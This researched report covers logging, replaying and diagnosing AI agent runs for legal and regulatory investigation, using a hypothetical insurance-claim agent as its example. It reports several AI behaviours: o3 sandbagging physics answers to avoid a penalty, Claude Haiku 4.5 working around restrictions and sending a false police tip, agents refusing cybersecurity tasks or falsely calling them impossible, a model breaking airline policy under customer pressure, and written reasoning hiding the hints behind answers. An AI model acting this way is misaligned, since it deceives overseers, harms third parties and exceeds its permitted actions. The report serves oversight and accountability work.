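OpenAI also offers dated versions of its models, which protect a deployer from unannounced changes to the model behind an undated name, but it eventually shuts them down. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 will shut down on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name, along with any versions that customers have fine-tuned. *Clarification needed*, also on the forum, quotes a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for gpt-5-2025-08-07. If the nursing agent had used that version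 on 2 March 2026, the insurer would have had just over nine months to rerun the claim, and many lawsuits take longer. Users in the thread were also unsure which model the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would refer to after its dated version shut down. A rerun under an undated name could therefore test a different model without the investigator realising.

Prompts can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026. Customers stored these prompts with the company and called them up by reference, so an insurer that logged only the reference might no longer have the text of its own system prompt.

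The surest way to keep a model available for replay is to save a copy of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A deployer can do this with a model whose weights are public, such as Qwen. With a hosted model, only the provider can save the weights, and an investigator would need the provider's help to run them.

### Tools that have moved on, and instructions nobody outside can see

Even with the same model, a rerun can produce a different decision if the data its tools retrieve has changed. Suppose the search on 2 March returned last year's policy and the insurer has since removed that edition from the database. A rerun with a live search would find the right policy and approve the claim, hiding the original fault. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing. They recommend recording what the tools returned and supplying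 those results during the rerun.

Outsiders have a harder time recreating a run because commercial AI products add instructions and memories that users often can't see or control. This is why Hagar used open-source agent software for the election experiment. A policyholder's expert who pasted the nursing claim into a public chatbot would be testing a different system from the insurer's, even if both used the same model.

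### Exact replay and replay from recorded results

Exact replay means recreating a run's conditions so closely that it must produce the same output. In principle, this works even with sampling. Hydari and Iqbal show why by imagining two copies of a model with the same input, settings and seed, whose calculations agree to the last digit. Both copies compute the same probabilities, so the same random draw selects the same token. Adding that token to both inputs keeps them identical, so every later token must match too. If the calculations differ at any step, for example because of batching or caching, the outputs are no longer guaranteed to match from that step on.

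In an October report on NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) does not claim that the software can replay a remote model exactly. The software's "exact" mode doesn't run anything and only reports whether the recorded run had a fixed software environment and a seed for every call.

The more useful mode, mocked replay, runs the agent's software again but answers its calls to models and tools from the record. For the nursing claim, the software would receive the model's original search request, then the original policy text, and so on up to the recommendation. The replay stops with an error if the software makes a call that has no match in the record or finishes without using every recorded response.

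Mocked replay tests the code around the model. If a bug in the insurer's scaffolding changed 120 to 80 on the way to the calculator, the replay would probably reproduce it and an engineer could trace it. But the replay can't show how often the model misreads a claims history, because it returns the same recorded misreading every time.

In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September paper, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier release replayed ten runs of an agent that decides whether software is ready to release. None of the replays called a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight got stuck trying to reach real computers over the network, because that release did not substitute tool results. The October release can supply recorded results for several kinds of tool, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation with it.

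What the insurer logged also limits what it can replay. At its lower recording levels, NovaFabric records some tool results only as a digest, a short code computed from the content. A digest can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the policy text from it.

A replay can also do harm if it runs tool calls live, for instance by sending the policyholder a second denial letter. NovaFabric sorts tool calls by their possible effects and runs the riskier kinds live only with the operator's permission.

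To test the model itself, an investigator has to run it again with the recorded search results held fixed. The new run may need a result that isn't in the log. For example, the log of the nursing claim might contain the answer to 120 minus 110, but if the model reads the history correctly on the rerun, it will need the answer to 120 minus 70, so the investigator also has to provide a working calculator.

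### What a hundred reruns can show

Statistical replay means running the same input many times and counting the outcomes. Suppose the insurer still has the full input and the same model version, and the log shows that the model sent 120 and 110 to the calculator. The insurer runs the claim 100 times with fresh random draws, and the agent recommends denial seven times.

The best estimate of the denial rate is then 7%. The Wilson interval gives a range for it:

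$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.07$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is about 3.4% to 13.7%. Seyedkazemi Ardebili uses this interval because the simplest alternative shrinks to a single point when every run has the same outcome. If none of the 100 reruns had ended in denial, the Wilson interval would still be 0 to 3.7%, so a clean set of reruns can't rule out an occasional failure.

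Seven denials are good evidence of a persistent fault. If the insurer had 1,000 claims just like this one, it should expect to have wrongly denied between 34 and 137 of them, which is reason enough to look for the others.

The calculator's inputs in the log show that the model misread the history on 2 March, so the 7% is not the probability that it did. The 93 approvals don't cast doubt on the logged denial either, because a result that occurs 7% of the time will sometimes occur. Without the log, the reruns would show only that the model could make this mistake.

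The interval also accounts only for random variation. If the provider had changed the model since March, 10,000 reruns would give a very precise estimate for the wrong model. The reruns also have to be independent. On a fully deterministic system, 100 reruns with the same seed all give the same output, so they count as one run.

### Changing one input to test a cause

Reruns are more informative when the investigator changes something. The insurer suspects that last year's 40 hours in the claims history cause the misreading, so it deletes that entry and runs the claim another 100 times, with no denials. If the entry made no difference, all seven denials would fall in the unedited group by chance only about 0.7% of the time, so the entry very probably contributes to the fault.

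Deleting anything could affect the output, so the insurer should also try deleting an irrelevant entry of similar length. In Hagar's experiment, the houseplant memory was the irrelevant entry. Hagar's software can also shuffle the order of the trials, so that if a provider updates its model halfway through, the change doesn't affect only one version of the input.

The test needs the original model, because another model may react differently to the same change. Hagar added a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 then cited an article containing misinformation in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, the figure fell from 26% to 20%, a drop that could be due to chance.

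NovaFabric has an experimental mode for such tests, but so far only a changed model output affects the rest of the rerun. A changed tool result appears in the new record but does not reach the agent, so an insurer could not yet use the mode to find out what its agent would have recommended if the calculator had returned 50.

### Why a rerun seldom replaces a lost log

Suppose the insurer has lost its log and doesn't know which edition of the policy the search returned, so it reruns the agent 100 times with each. The agent denies the claim 7 times with the current policy and 98 times with last year's. Since a denial is 14 times as likely with the old policy, it looks as though the search returned that edition and caused the denial.

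That conclusion depends on how often the search returned the old policy. If half of that week's searches returned it, the old policy is 14 times as likely as a misreading to explain the denial. If only one in 500 did, the old policy would lead to denials in about 0.2% of runs and misreading in about 7%, which makes misreading roughly 36 times as likely. The 200 reruns can't settle the question without the retrieval record, which is part of what the insurer lost.

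This matters in US federal courts, where Rule 37(e) applies only if the lost information can't be restored or replaced. There appears to be no reported ruling on whether a rerun counts as a replacement. It generally shouldn't, because a rerun shows how the system behaves on the day of the test. Seyedkazemi Ardebili makes the same point about AI models that change over time, writing that "Run it again" is "a new experiment, not a reproduction". An insurer could still offer reruns as expert evidence, and the policyholder could then challenge the insurer's choice of model version, settings and policy text.

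Replay can sometimes replace a lost result. If the same version of the faulty calculator still returns 10 when given 120 and 70, that output is a good substitute for the lost one, as long as somebody can prove what the inputs were. An insurer that ran its own model deterministically from the start, and kept the inputs and seed, could regenerate a lost recommendation. But replay can't recover lost inputs, because it only works from inputs to outputs.

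## How often do investigators find the cause when they have the logs?

Researchers mostly study this question by giving AI models the logs of failed agent runs and asking them to find the cause. On failures that arose naturally, good methods from 2026 identify the exact step that went wrong about a quarter to half of the time. They are better at identifying the component responsible. Scores of 80% or 90% come from runs in which researchers planted the error.

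### The first benchmarks

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test set of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and human designers built the other, Magentic-One.

The benchmark defines the cause as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If $Z(\tau)$ is 1 when run $\tau$ fails and 0 when it succeeds, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it, the cause is

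$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

If the search in the nursing claim returned last year's policy, $t^*$ is the search. The calculator's answer of 10 was also wrong for the policyholder, but that error followed from the search.

Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs to produce the answer key, or 27 minutes a run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. AI models then searched each log for the error by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. At best, they identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One's long logs, no method found the exact step more than 9% of the time.

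*TRAIL* (2025) tests whether models can find every error in a run, rather than only the one that decided the outcome. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 logs from agents that answer research questions or repair software. The strictest score is the share of a model's flagged errors that match the annotators' in both location and type. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research logs and 5.0% on the software logs.

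### The best results of 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps drew on information from which earlier ones, then traces the failure back through the map. It found the responsible agent in 72.3% of Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%.

They also repeated the 2025 experiment of reading the whole log at once, using three newer models. The models found the exact step only 15% to 18% of the time, but came within three steps in 61% to 73% of runs. That would help an engineer with a hundred-step log, but not in the nursing claim, where three steps in either direction cover most of the run. *FALAT* (2026) likewise found that a larger model alone doesn't reliably solve the problem.

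The exact step where a failure occurred is still harder to identify in Magentic-One than in the systems assembled by algorithm. *ReCast* (2026) reports 33.3% accuracy on Magentic-One and 45.4% on the others, and *FALAT* reports 29.1% and 46.0%.

A complaint can give the search a starting point. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from whatever a user objected to and asks a model which hypothetical repair would have fixed it, without running the agent again. The method is designed for complaints like a policyholder's letter saying "I had 50 hours left". The Who&When benchmark has no user complaints, so the paper substitutes a message describing the failure. The method still beat the strongest methods it was compared against, by a relative 37% on one half of the benchmark and 14% on the other.

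The largest improvement was on TRAIL. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.6% on the research logs and 63.8% on the software logs when it assessed each step separately, compared with 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each log in one go. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, whose method they were testing. The score counts only the errors that a method flags, so it doesn't measure how many errors the method missed.

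### Why planted errors are easier to find

Who&When Pro is a larger successor to Who&When. Its creators told an agent to make a mistake at a chosen step and then let the run continue, so they know where the error is without asking experts. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to compare the wording of the steps, and it found the planted error in 90.9% of 6,257 runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the benchmark's single-agent runs out of its tests because scores on them were already close to the maximum.

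The program from Duan and colleagues did much worse on TraceElephant, a benchmark of natural failures, finding the right step 27.1% of the time. Xu and Gao (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error, so choosing the last step that has any reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time, without reading the text. In that system and one other, a program that looks at the reasoning in each step separately finds at least 95% of the errors. Those two systems supply 57% of the text runs in Who&When Pro.

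Models trained on such runs can score well without learning to recognize the error. Xu and Gao trained two models on the first system, and both scored almost 100%. When they added ordinary reasoning after the error, the scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. On a different benchmark, a program that read only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors and 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found fewer of the planted errors (48.1%) but more of the natural ones (54.5%), which are the kind an insurer would face.

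An insurer choosing a tool to investigate its agent should therefore ask how the tool performs on natural failures. Even those scores are approximate, because experts disagree about the answers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TraceElephant, measured how much its annotators agreed before they discussed the cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.72 on which component was at fault and 0.64 on which step.

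TraceElephant also defines a cause differently from Who&When. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, TraceElephant places the failure at the missed check. In the nursing claim, if the adjuster counts as a component, the cause would be the four-second approval under this rule and the search under the Who&When rule. Both answers are reasonable because an engineer and a court want to know different things.

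### What happens when part of the log is missing

Chen and colleagues collected logs of 220 failed runs, including everything the agents received and produced. They then gave the logs, with parts hidden, to an AI investigator that could search them. In the table, "background" means the task's instructions and the system description.

| What the investigator could see | Right component | Right step |
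|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| No background | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No background or inputs | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs and background from the logs cut the chance of finding the right step by almost half, but the chance of finding the right component by less than a fifth. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the older Who&When logs, which contain only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause.

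These figures assume that the investigator knows the right answer to the task, as the policyholder's expert would. With the full log, the investigator identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time when given the right answer and 26% of the time without it. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspect step raised those rates to 33% and 28%, respectively.

Zhu and Pu (2026) ran a more controlled test in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They built 216 faulty runs in which one component picks the wrong record, several normal steps follow, and the system then updates that record. With the full log, five models found the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of runs. When Zhu and Pu kept only the general fields that fit the OpenTelemetry format, the models could still tell almost perfectly that something had failed, but they found where it began at most 0.5% of the time. About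 99% of their answers named the later update instead. In the nursing claim, the equivalent mistake would be blaming the calculator because it returned 10.

Removing only the content of the decisions reduced every model's accuracy to zero. This is partly because the researchers paired runs that had different origins but looked identical without that content, so any investigator could only guess between them. These logs don't show the cause, and Zhu and Pu told the models that they could say so. In the fuller of these ambiguous logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time. Telling the models to rule out alternative causes first reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude, but made no difference for DeepSeek or Qwen. A confident diagnosis from an AI investigator is therefore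 weak evidence that the log supports it.

Final answers are even less informative. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) examined 216 failed runs and found that the final answer alone was enough for a complete diagnosis in 14. In the other 202, linked records of the run added information about the failure.

A missing log matters less if the same facts survive elsewhere. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that look for faults in data-processing systems. GPT-5 ranked the true cause first 43% of the time with the log of the failed build and 42% without it. The agents could still work from the exact error message, the code and the data. The experiment covered only ten cases. The setup most resembles a nursing claim in which the insurer has lost its log but still has the search result and the calculator's inputs in another system.

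### What the logs showed that the scores had hidden

Investigators may also find that the fault lies in the standard they used to judge the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The test has 50 tasks, and the usual score is the share that an agent completes correctly on all five attempts.

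The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent completed, or that the more capable agents failed more often. They gave the logs to AI judges and then checked every task by hand. Half of the tasks, 25 in all, had faults. In nine the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty ones. An agent that followed the policy correctly would therefore usually have failed them. Because the search began with tasks that agents failed, it was less likely to find faults that make a task too easy.

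The logs also showed differences between models that an airline could not have seen from their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but in 13 tasks where the customer pushed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and break the policy.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI judges make mistakes, and that using one unreliable system to check another could lead to an endless series of checks. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This is persuasive for a behaviour like issuing an unauthorised refund, but the Who&When results suggest that it is less true of finding a cause.

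### A method for reading many logs

The nursing insurer could search thousands of other claims for the same fault by following the seven steps that Dubois and colleagues set out: define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner to detect the pattern, validate the scanner, and use the results.

The researchers' own example began with models that did surprisingly badly at cybersecurity exercises. A few logs showed that some agents had refused to continue because the task seemed dangerous. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so the researchers used a language model to sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Its labels matched human labels on 99.0% of 400 samples. The comparison also showed that their definitions didn't cover agents that gave up while claiming the task was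 impossible, so they added that behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal.

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so the 99% figure wouldn't apply to a search for misread claims histories. Even if a scanner wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs, an insurer with 100,000 of them would have about 1,000 false alarms to read. Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking a sample of the runs that the scanner did not flag, to find out what it misses.

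### Is written reasoning good evidence?

Written reasoning helps an investigator find where a run went wrong. Xu and Gao removed all the reasoning from runs of the system where they had found that it stops after the planted error, then asked three models to find the mistake. Accuracy fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. The reasoning often contains the mistake itself. In one run, the agent writes that a book is ready to be put in its place, although an earlier step records that the book was not there.

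A model's written reasoning is less reliable as an account of why the model did something. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic researchers reported a similar result in 2025. They added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both experiments used older models.

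A model's written reasoning can still reveal something that no other record would. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrong because doing too well would bring a penalty. Without that text, the wrong answers would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

An agent's own conclusions can mislead whoever checks them. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested AI auditors with and without a field containing the conclusion of the agents they were checking. When GPT-4.1 Mini's agents were wrong, the auditor got the right answer 4.1% of the time with the field and 45.2% without it. But when the agents were right, hiding the field lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. These results suggest that an investigator of the nursing claim should check the policy and the claims history before reading the agent's reason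 for the denial.

Logs may contain less reasoning in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Records of inputs and tool calls will then matter more, because they don't depend on the model's explanations.

### When nobody looks at the record

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla said it didn't have the record, but the record had survived. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

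The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, but Tesla said it could not find the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs had recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. The recovered data showed that the car had sent Tesla a copy shortly after the crash, and Tesla then found that copy on its own servers. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

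That month a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the damages came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. If the plaintiffs had accepted Tesla's first answer, the jury would have decided the case without that data. When a company says a log is unavailable, investigators can ask who looked for it, where they looked, and whether they knew how to read what they found.

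Tesla knew there had been a crash, but Anthropic had nothing as obvious to prompt an investigation. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and the action went undetected for about two months. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

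Anthropic eventually identified the model that sent the tip, so some record of the run had evidently survived. But for two months the company had no check that picked out that run from the others. Kirgis and colleagues advise that when an act is rare and dangerous, a scanner should miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises more false alarms, because people can quickly dismiss those. A simple rule that flagged every form an agent submitted to an outside website might have found the tip within days. The nursing insurer could do something similar by having a second person read every denial that an adjuster approved in under ten seconds.

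## Must a log be made in the first place?

US law imposes no general duty to log what an AI system does. The law on spoliation applies to evidence that a party had and then lost, so an organisation that never recorded anything usually faces little risk under it. Some laws do require records of particular kinds of decision, but few mention prompts, outputs or tool calls. The EU's logging duty for high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

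### Losing a record and never making one

Rule 37(e) covers electronic information that "should have been preserved" and "is lost". Suppose the nursing insurer forgets to suspend deletion after the lawyer's letter. It loses the log and may face sanctions. A second insurer runs the same agent but never switched on the optional fields for inputs, outputs and tool contents. It has no text to lose, so its policyholder has no remedy under the rule. The insurer that kept better records is worse off in court, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to log less.

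It can be hard to distinguish losing a record from never making one, because every prompt exists somewhere, at least briefly. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 copyright case in California, film studios wanted to know which files users of the website TorrentSpy had requested. The site had switched off its server logs, and its operators argued that a court couldn't make them create new records. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian held that the requests were already stored information while they were in the server's working memory. She ordered the operators to start keeping them, with users' internet addresses masked, but declined to punish them for not doing so earlier.

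By the same reasoning, a court could order the second insurer to switch on full logging for future claims, but the order would come too late for the disputed claim.

### Zero data retention

An insurer that agrees to zero data retention with its model provider gives up the provider's record in advance. Confidentiality is a good reason to do this, because a hospital letter that the provider never stores can't leak from its servers or be produced in someone else's lawsuit. When a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations in 2025, OpenAI told business customers that the order did not affect those using its API with zero data retention.

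The insurer can still keep its own copy of each input and output. An insurer that keeps no copy would be in a weaker position if it switched to zero data retention after hearing from the policyholder's lawyer than if it had always used it, because it would have stopped making a record it knew somebody wanted.

### Police reports without a first draft

Axon, which sells body cameras to police forces, launched Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in the marked gaps, edits the text and copies it into the department's system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches"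 for its customers and for prosecutors.

Suppose a report states that a suspect reached towards his waistband, the video is too dark to show it, and the officer no longer remembers. If the phrase was in the model's first draft, the model either took it from something said on the recording or made it up. If it wasn't, the officer added it. A defence lawyer would question the officer differently in the two cases, but can't tell them apart without the draft.

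The defendant has little recourse under the US Constitution. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence do not violate due process unless they act in bad faith. A defendant would have difficulty proving bad faith in a single case when the software discards every draft.

California dealt with the problem by statute. Since 1 January 2026, SB 524 has required police agencies to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Each page of the report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the contents are true. The law doesn't require agencies to keep the instructions the software gave the model or to record the model's exact version. But with the draft and the footage,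 a lawyer could find out who wrote the sentence about the waistband and check it against the recording.

### Chinook

Canada's immigration department built Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to speed up decisions on visas and permits. Chinook copies applicants' details from the department's case system into a spreadsheet, where an officer can work through many applications together and make notes. The department kept the decision and the final reasons in its case system but did not keep the working notes. The department says Chinook contains no AI, but an applicant still faces the same difficulty as the nursing policyholder, because the final reasons don't show how the officer reached them or how much of the file the officer read.

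In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit argued that the department's use of Chinook made the decision unfair and unreasonable. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court rejected the argument. He accepted that AI, as he described it, had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. The court had to judge from the record whether that decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. He wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

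The ruling was about the use of the tool rather than the missing notes, but by its logic, pointing out that notes are missing would help an applicant little, because the decision stands if the reasons on file are adequate. That is a sensible test of whether an applicant qualified for a permit, but a weaker test of whether anybody considered the application, since standard wording can look adequate even on a file that nobody read. In the nursing claim, if the insurer promised a proper human review, the policyholder paid partly for that review.

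### Laws that require a record

The main rules differ in whether they tell an organisation to make a record or only to keep one.

| Rule | What it covers | How long | Status in December 2026 | Does it name prompts, outputs or tool calls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | "Events" in high-risk AI systems | At least six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
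| California SB 524 | The AI's first draft of a police report, its user and the footage | As long as the official report | In force | Yes, the first draft |
| California employment regulations | Data that an automated-decision system used or produced | Four years | In force | Not by name, but inputs and outputs fit the definition |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' business records and communications | Three years for most communications | In force | No |
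| UN Regulation 157 | A fixed list of events in automated driving | Roughly six months of use | In force in countries that apply it | No |
| US Federal Records Act | Adequate documentation of agencies' decisions | Depends on the type of record | In force | No, but official guidance discusses prompts and outputs |

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 12, a provider must build a high-risk AI system so that it can log "events" automatically for as long as it is in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*).

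Under the Act, anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is a provider, so an insurer that builds a claims agent on a rented model could be both provider and deployer. Such an insurer couldn't blame a zero data retention contract for a missing log, because Article 12 applies to the system it built.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law's recitals, the EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were both running late, which threatened to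 raise compliance costs significantly.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. A company that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. An insurer that launched its agent in November 2027 might therefore run it for years without the logs that Article 12 requires, unless replacing the underlying model counted as a significant design change.

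The nursing agent might not qualify as high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or healthcare. It doesn't include AI that handles claims under a private policy, so a public health fund could have to log a calculation that a private insurer could leave unrecorded.

For systems that do qualify, Article 12 leaves open what counts as an event. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, systems must log events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring a product after its sale, and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match,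 and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that, for everything else, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

A company could argue that "calculator called, result returned" counts as an event. In the nursing claim, that entry wouldn't distinguish between any of the technical faults. A regulator could reply that such a log doesn't help anyone identify a risk, one of the purposes listed in Article 12. The regulator has the better argument, but the company's position remains arguable until a court or a standard settles the point.

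*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter standard. When people and AI systems share high-risk work, it says, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad handovers and weak oversight. On that view, the insurer would have to record what the adjuster did in those four seconds. The paper gives good advice for designing a log, but its reading of Article 12 is doubtful, because the article concerns events that a system can record automatically. Much of what an adjuster reads or thinks about would leave no trace in the system.

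The six-month minimum would have helped the nursing policyholder. An insurer under this rule would have had to keep the log of 2 March until at least 2 September, more than four months after the lawyer's letter. A policyholder who first saw a lawyer in October might still find the log gone. One could argue, though, that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of an insurance system should be as long as the time people have to sue.

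The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some obligations for AI in regulated products if the law for that sector already gives equal protection. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. This power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a hospital could still have to keep a medical device's logs even if its manufacturer had been partly exempted. Machinery is moving to separate rules. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to those rules that reflect the ones in the Act, including Article 19.

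### The draft logging standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes the standard's subject as common capabilities and requirements for the "logging of events in AI systems", using the same broad word, "events", as the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) says that the draft also contains an information model, meaning a common structure for the entries, and that organisations should use the standard alongside a risk management system.

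The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a second standard, prEN 18229-1, specifically for the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for publication on 14 June 2027 and prEN 18229-1 for 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months before the first logging duties begin, which isn't long for a company that has to rebuild its software.

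Companies can choose whether to follow a standard. If the European Commission formally recognises one under the Act, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An insurer that logged too little could then cite the standard in its defence, so the list of required fields will matter a great deal.

### Employment, securities, driving and insurance

California's civil rights regulations on employment have covered automated decisions since 1 October 2025. Employers must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, twice the previous period for employment records. This includes data a system used and data that resulted from its use, so it should cover both a job applicant's CV and the score a screening tool gave it. But the rule applies to records that an employer "created or received". If a tool shows a recruiter a ranking and never saves it, the employer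 might argue it had no record to keep. The applicant could reply that the tool created one when it produced the ranking.

US securities law separates the duty to make a record from the duty to keep it. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records that a broker-dealer must make, such as a memorandum of each customer order. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them, and also requires it to keep communications about its business, most of them for three years. If an AI agent emails a client about a share, the firm must keep the email. It may not have to keep the prompt behind the email, because it is unclear whether a call from the firm's own software to a model counts as a communication.

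The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, suggested in its 2026 oversight report that firms monitor prompts and outputs. For example, firms could store logs of both and track which version of a model they used and when. This is advice, but firms could reasonably treat it as a sign of what an examiner will ask for.

Unlike the AI Act, UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, lists the events that must be logged. The car must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The recorder needs room for about 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the car or the driver was in control at the time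 of a crash, but not why the system failed to detect a lorry, because the regulation doesn't require the recorder to store camera images.

A fixed list works here because the regulation covers one kind of machine and mainly has to answer one question. A list for AI agents in general would have to cover tools that don't exist yet.

The nursing insurer may already have a more useful duty under ordinary insurance law. California's claims-handling regulations require insurers to keep files detailed enough that "pertinent events and the dates of the events can be reconstructed". The rule was written long before language models were used to assess claims, but it doesn't depend on the technology. The adjuster's approval is plainly a pertinent event. An examiner could argue that the agent's search for the policy is one too, since a claims clerk who looked up the wrong edition would have left a note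 or a photocopy in the file.

### Public agencies

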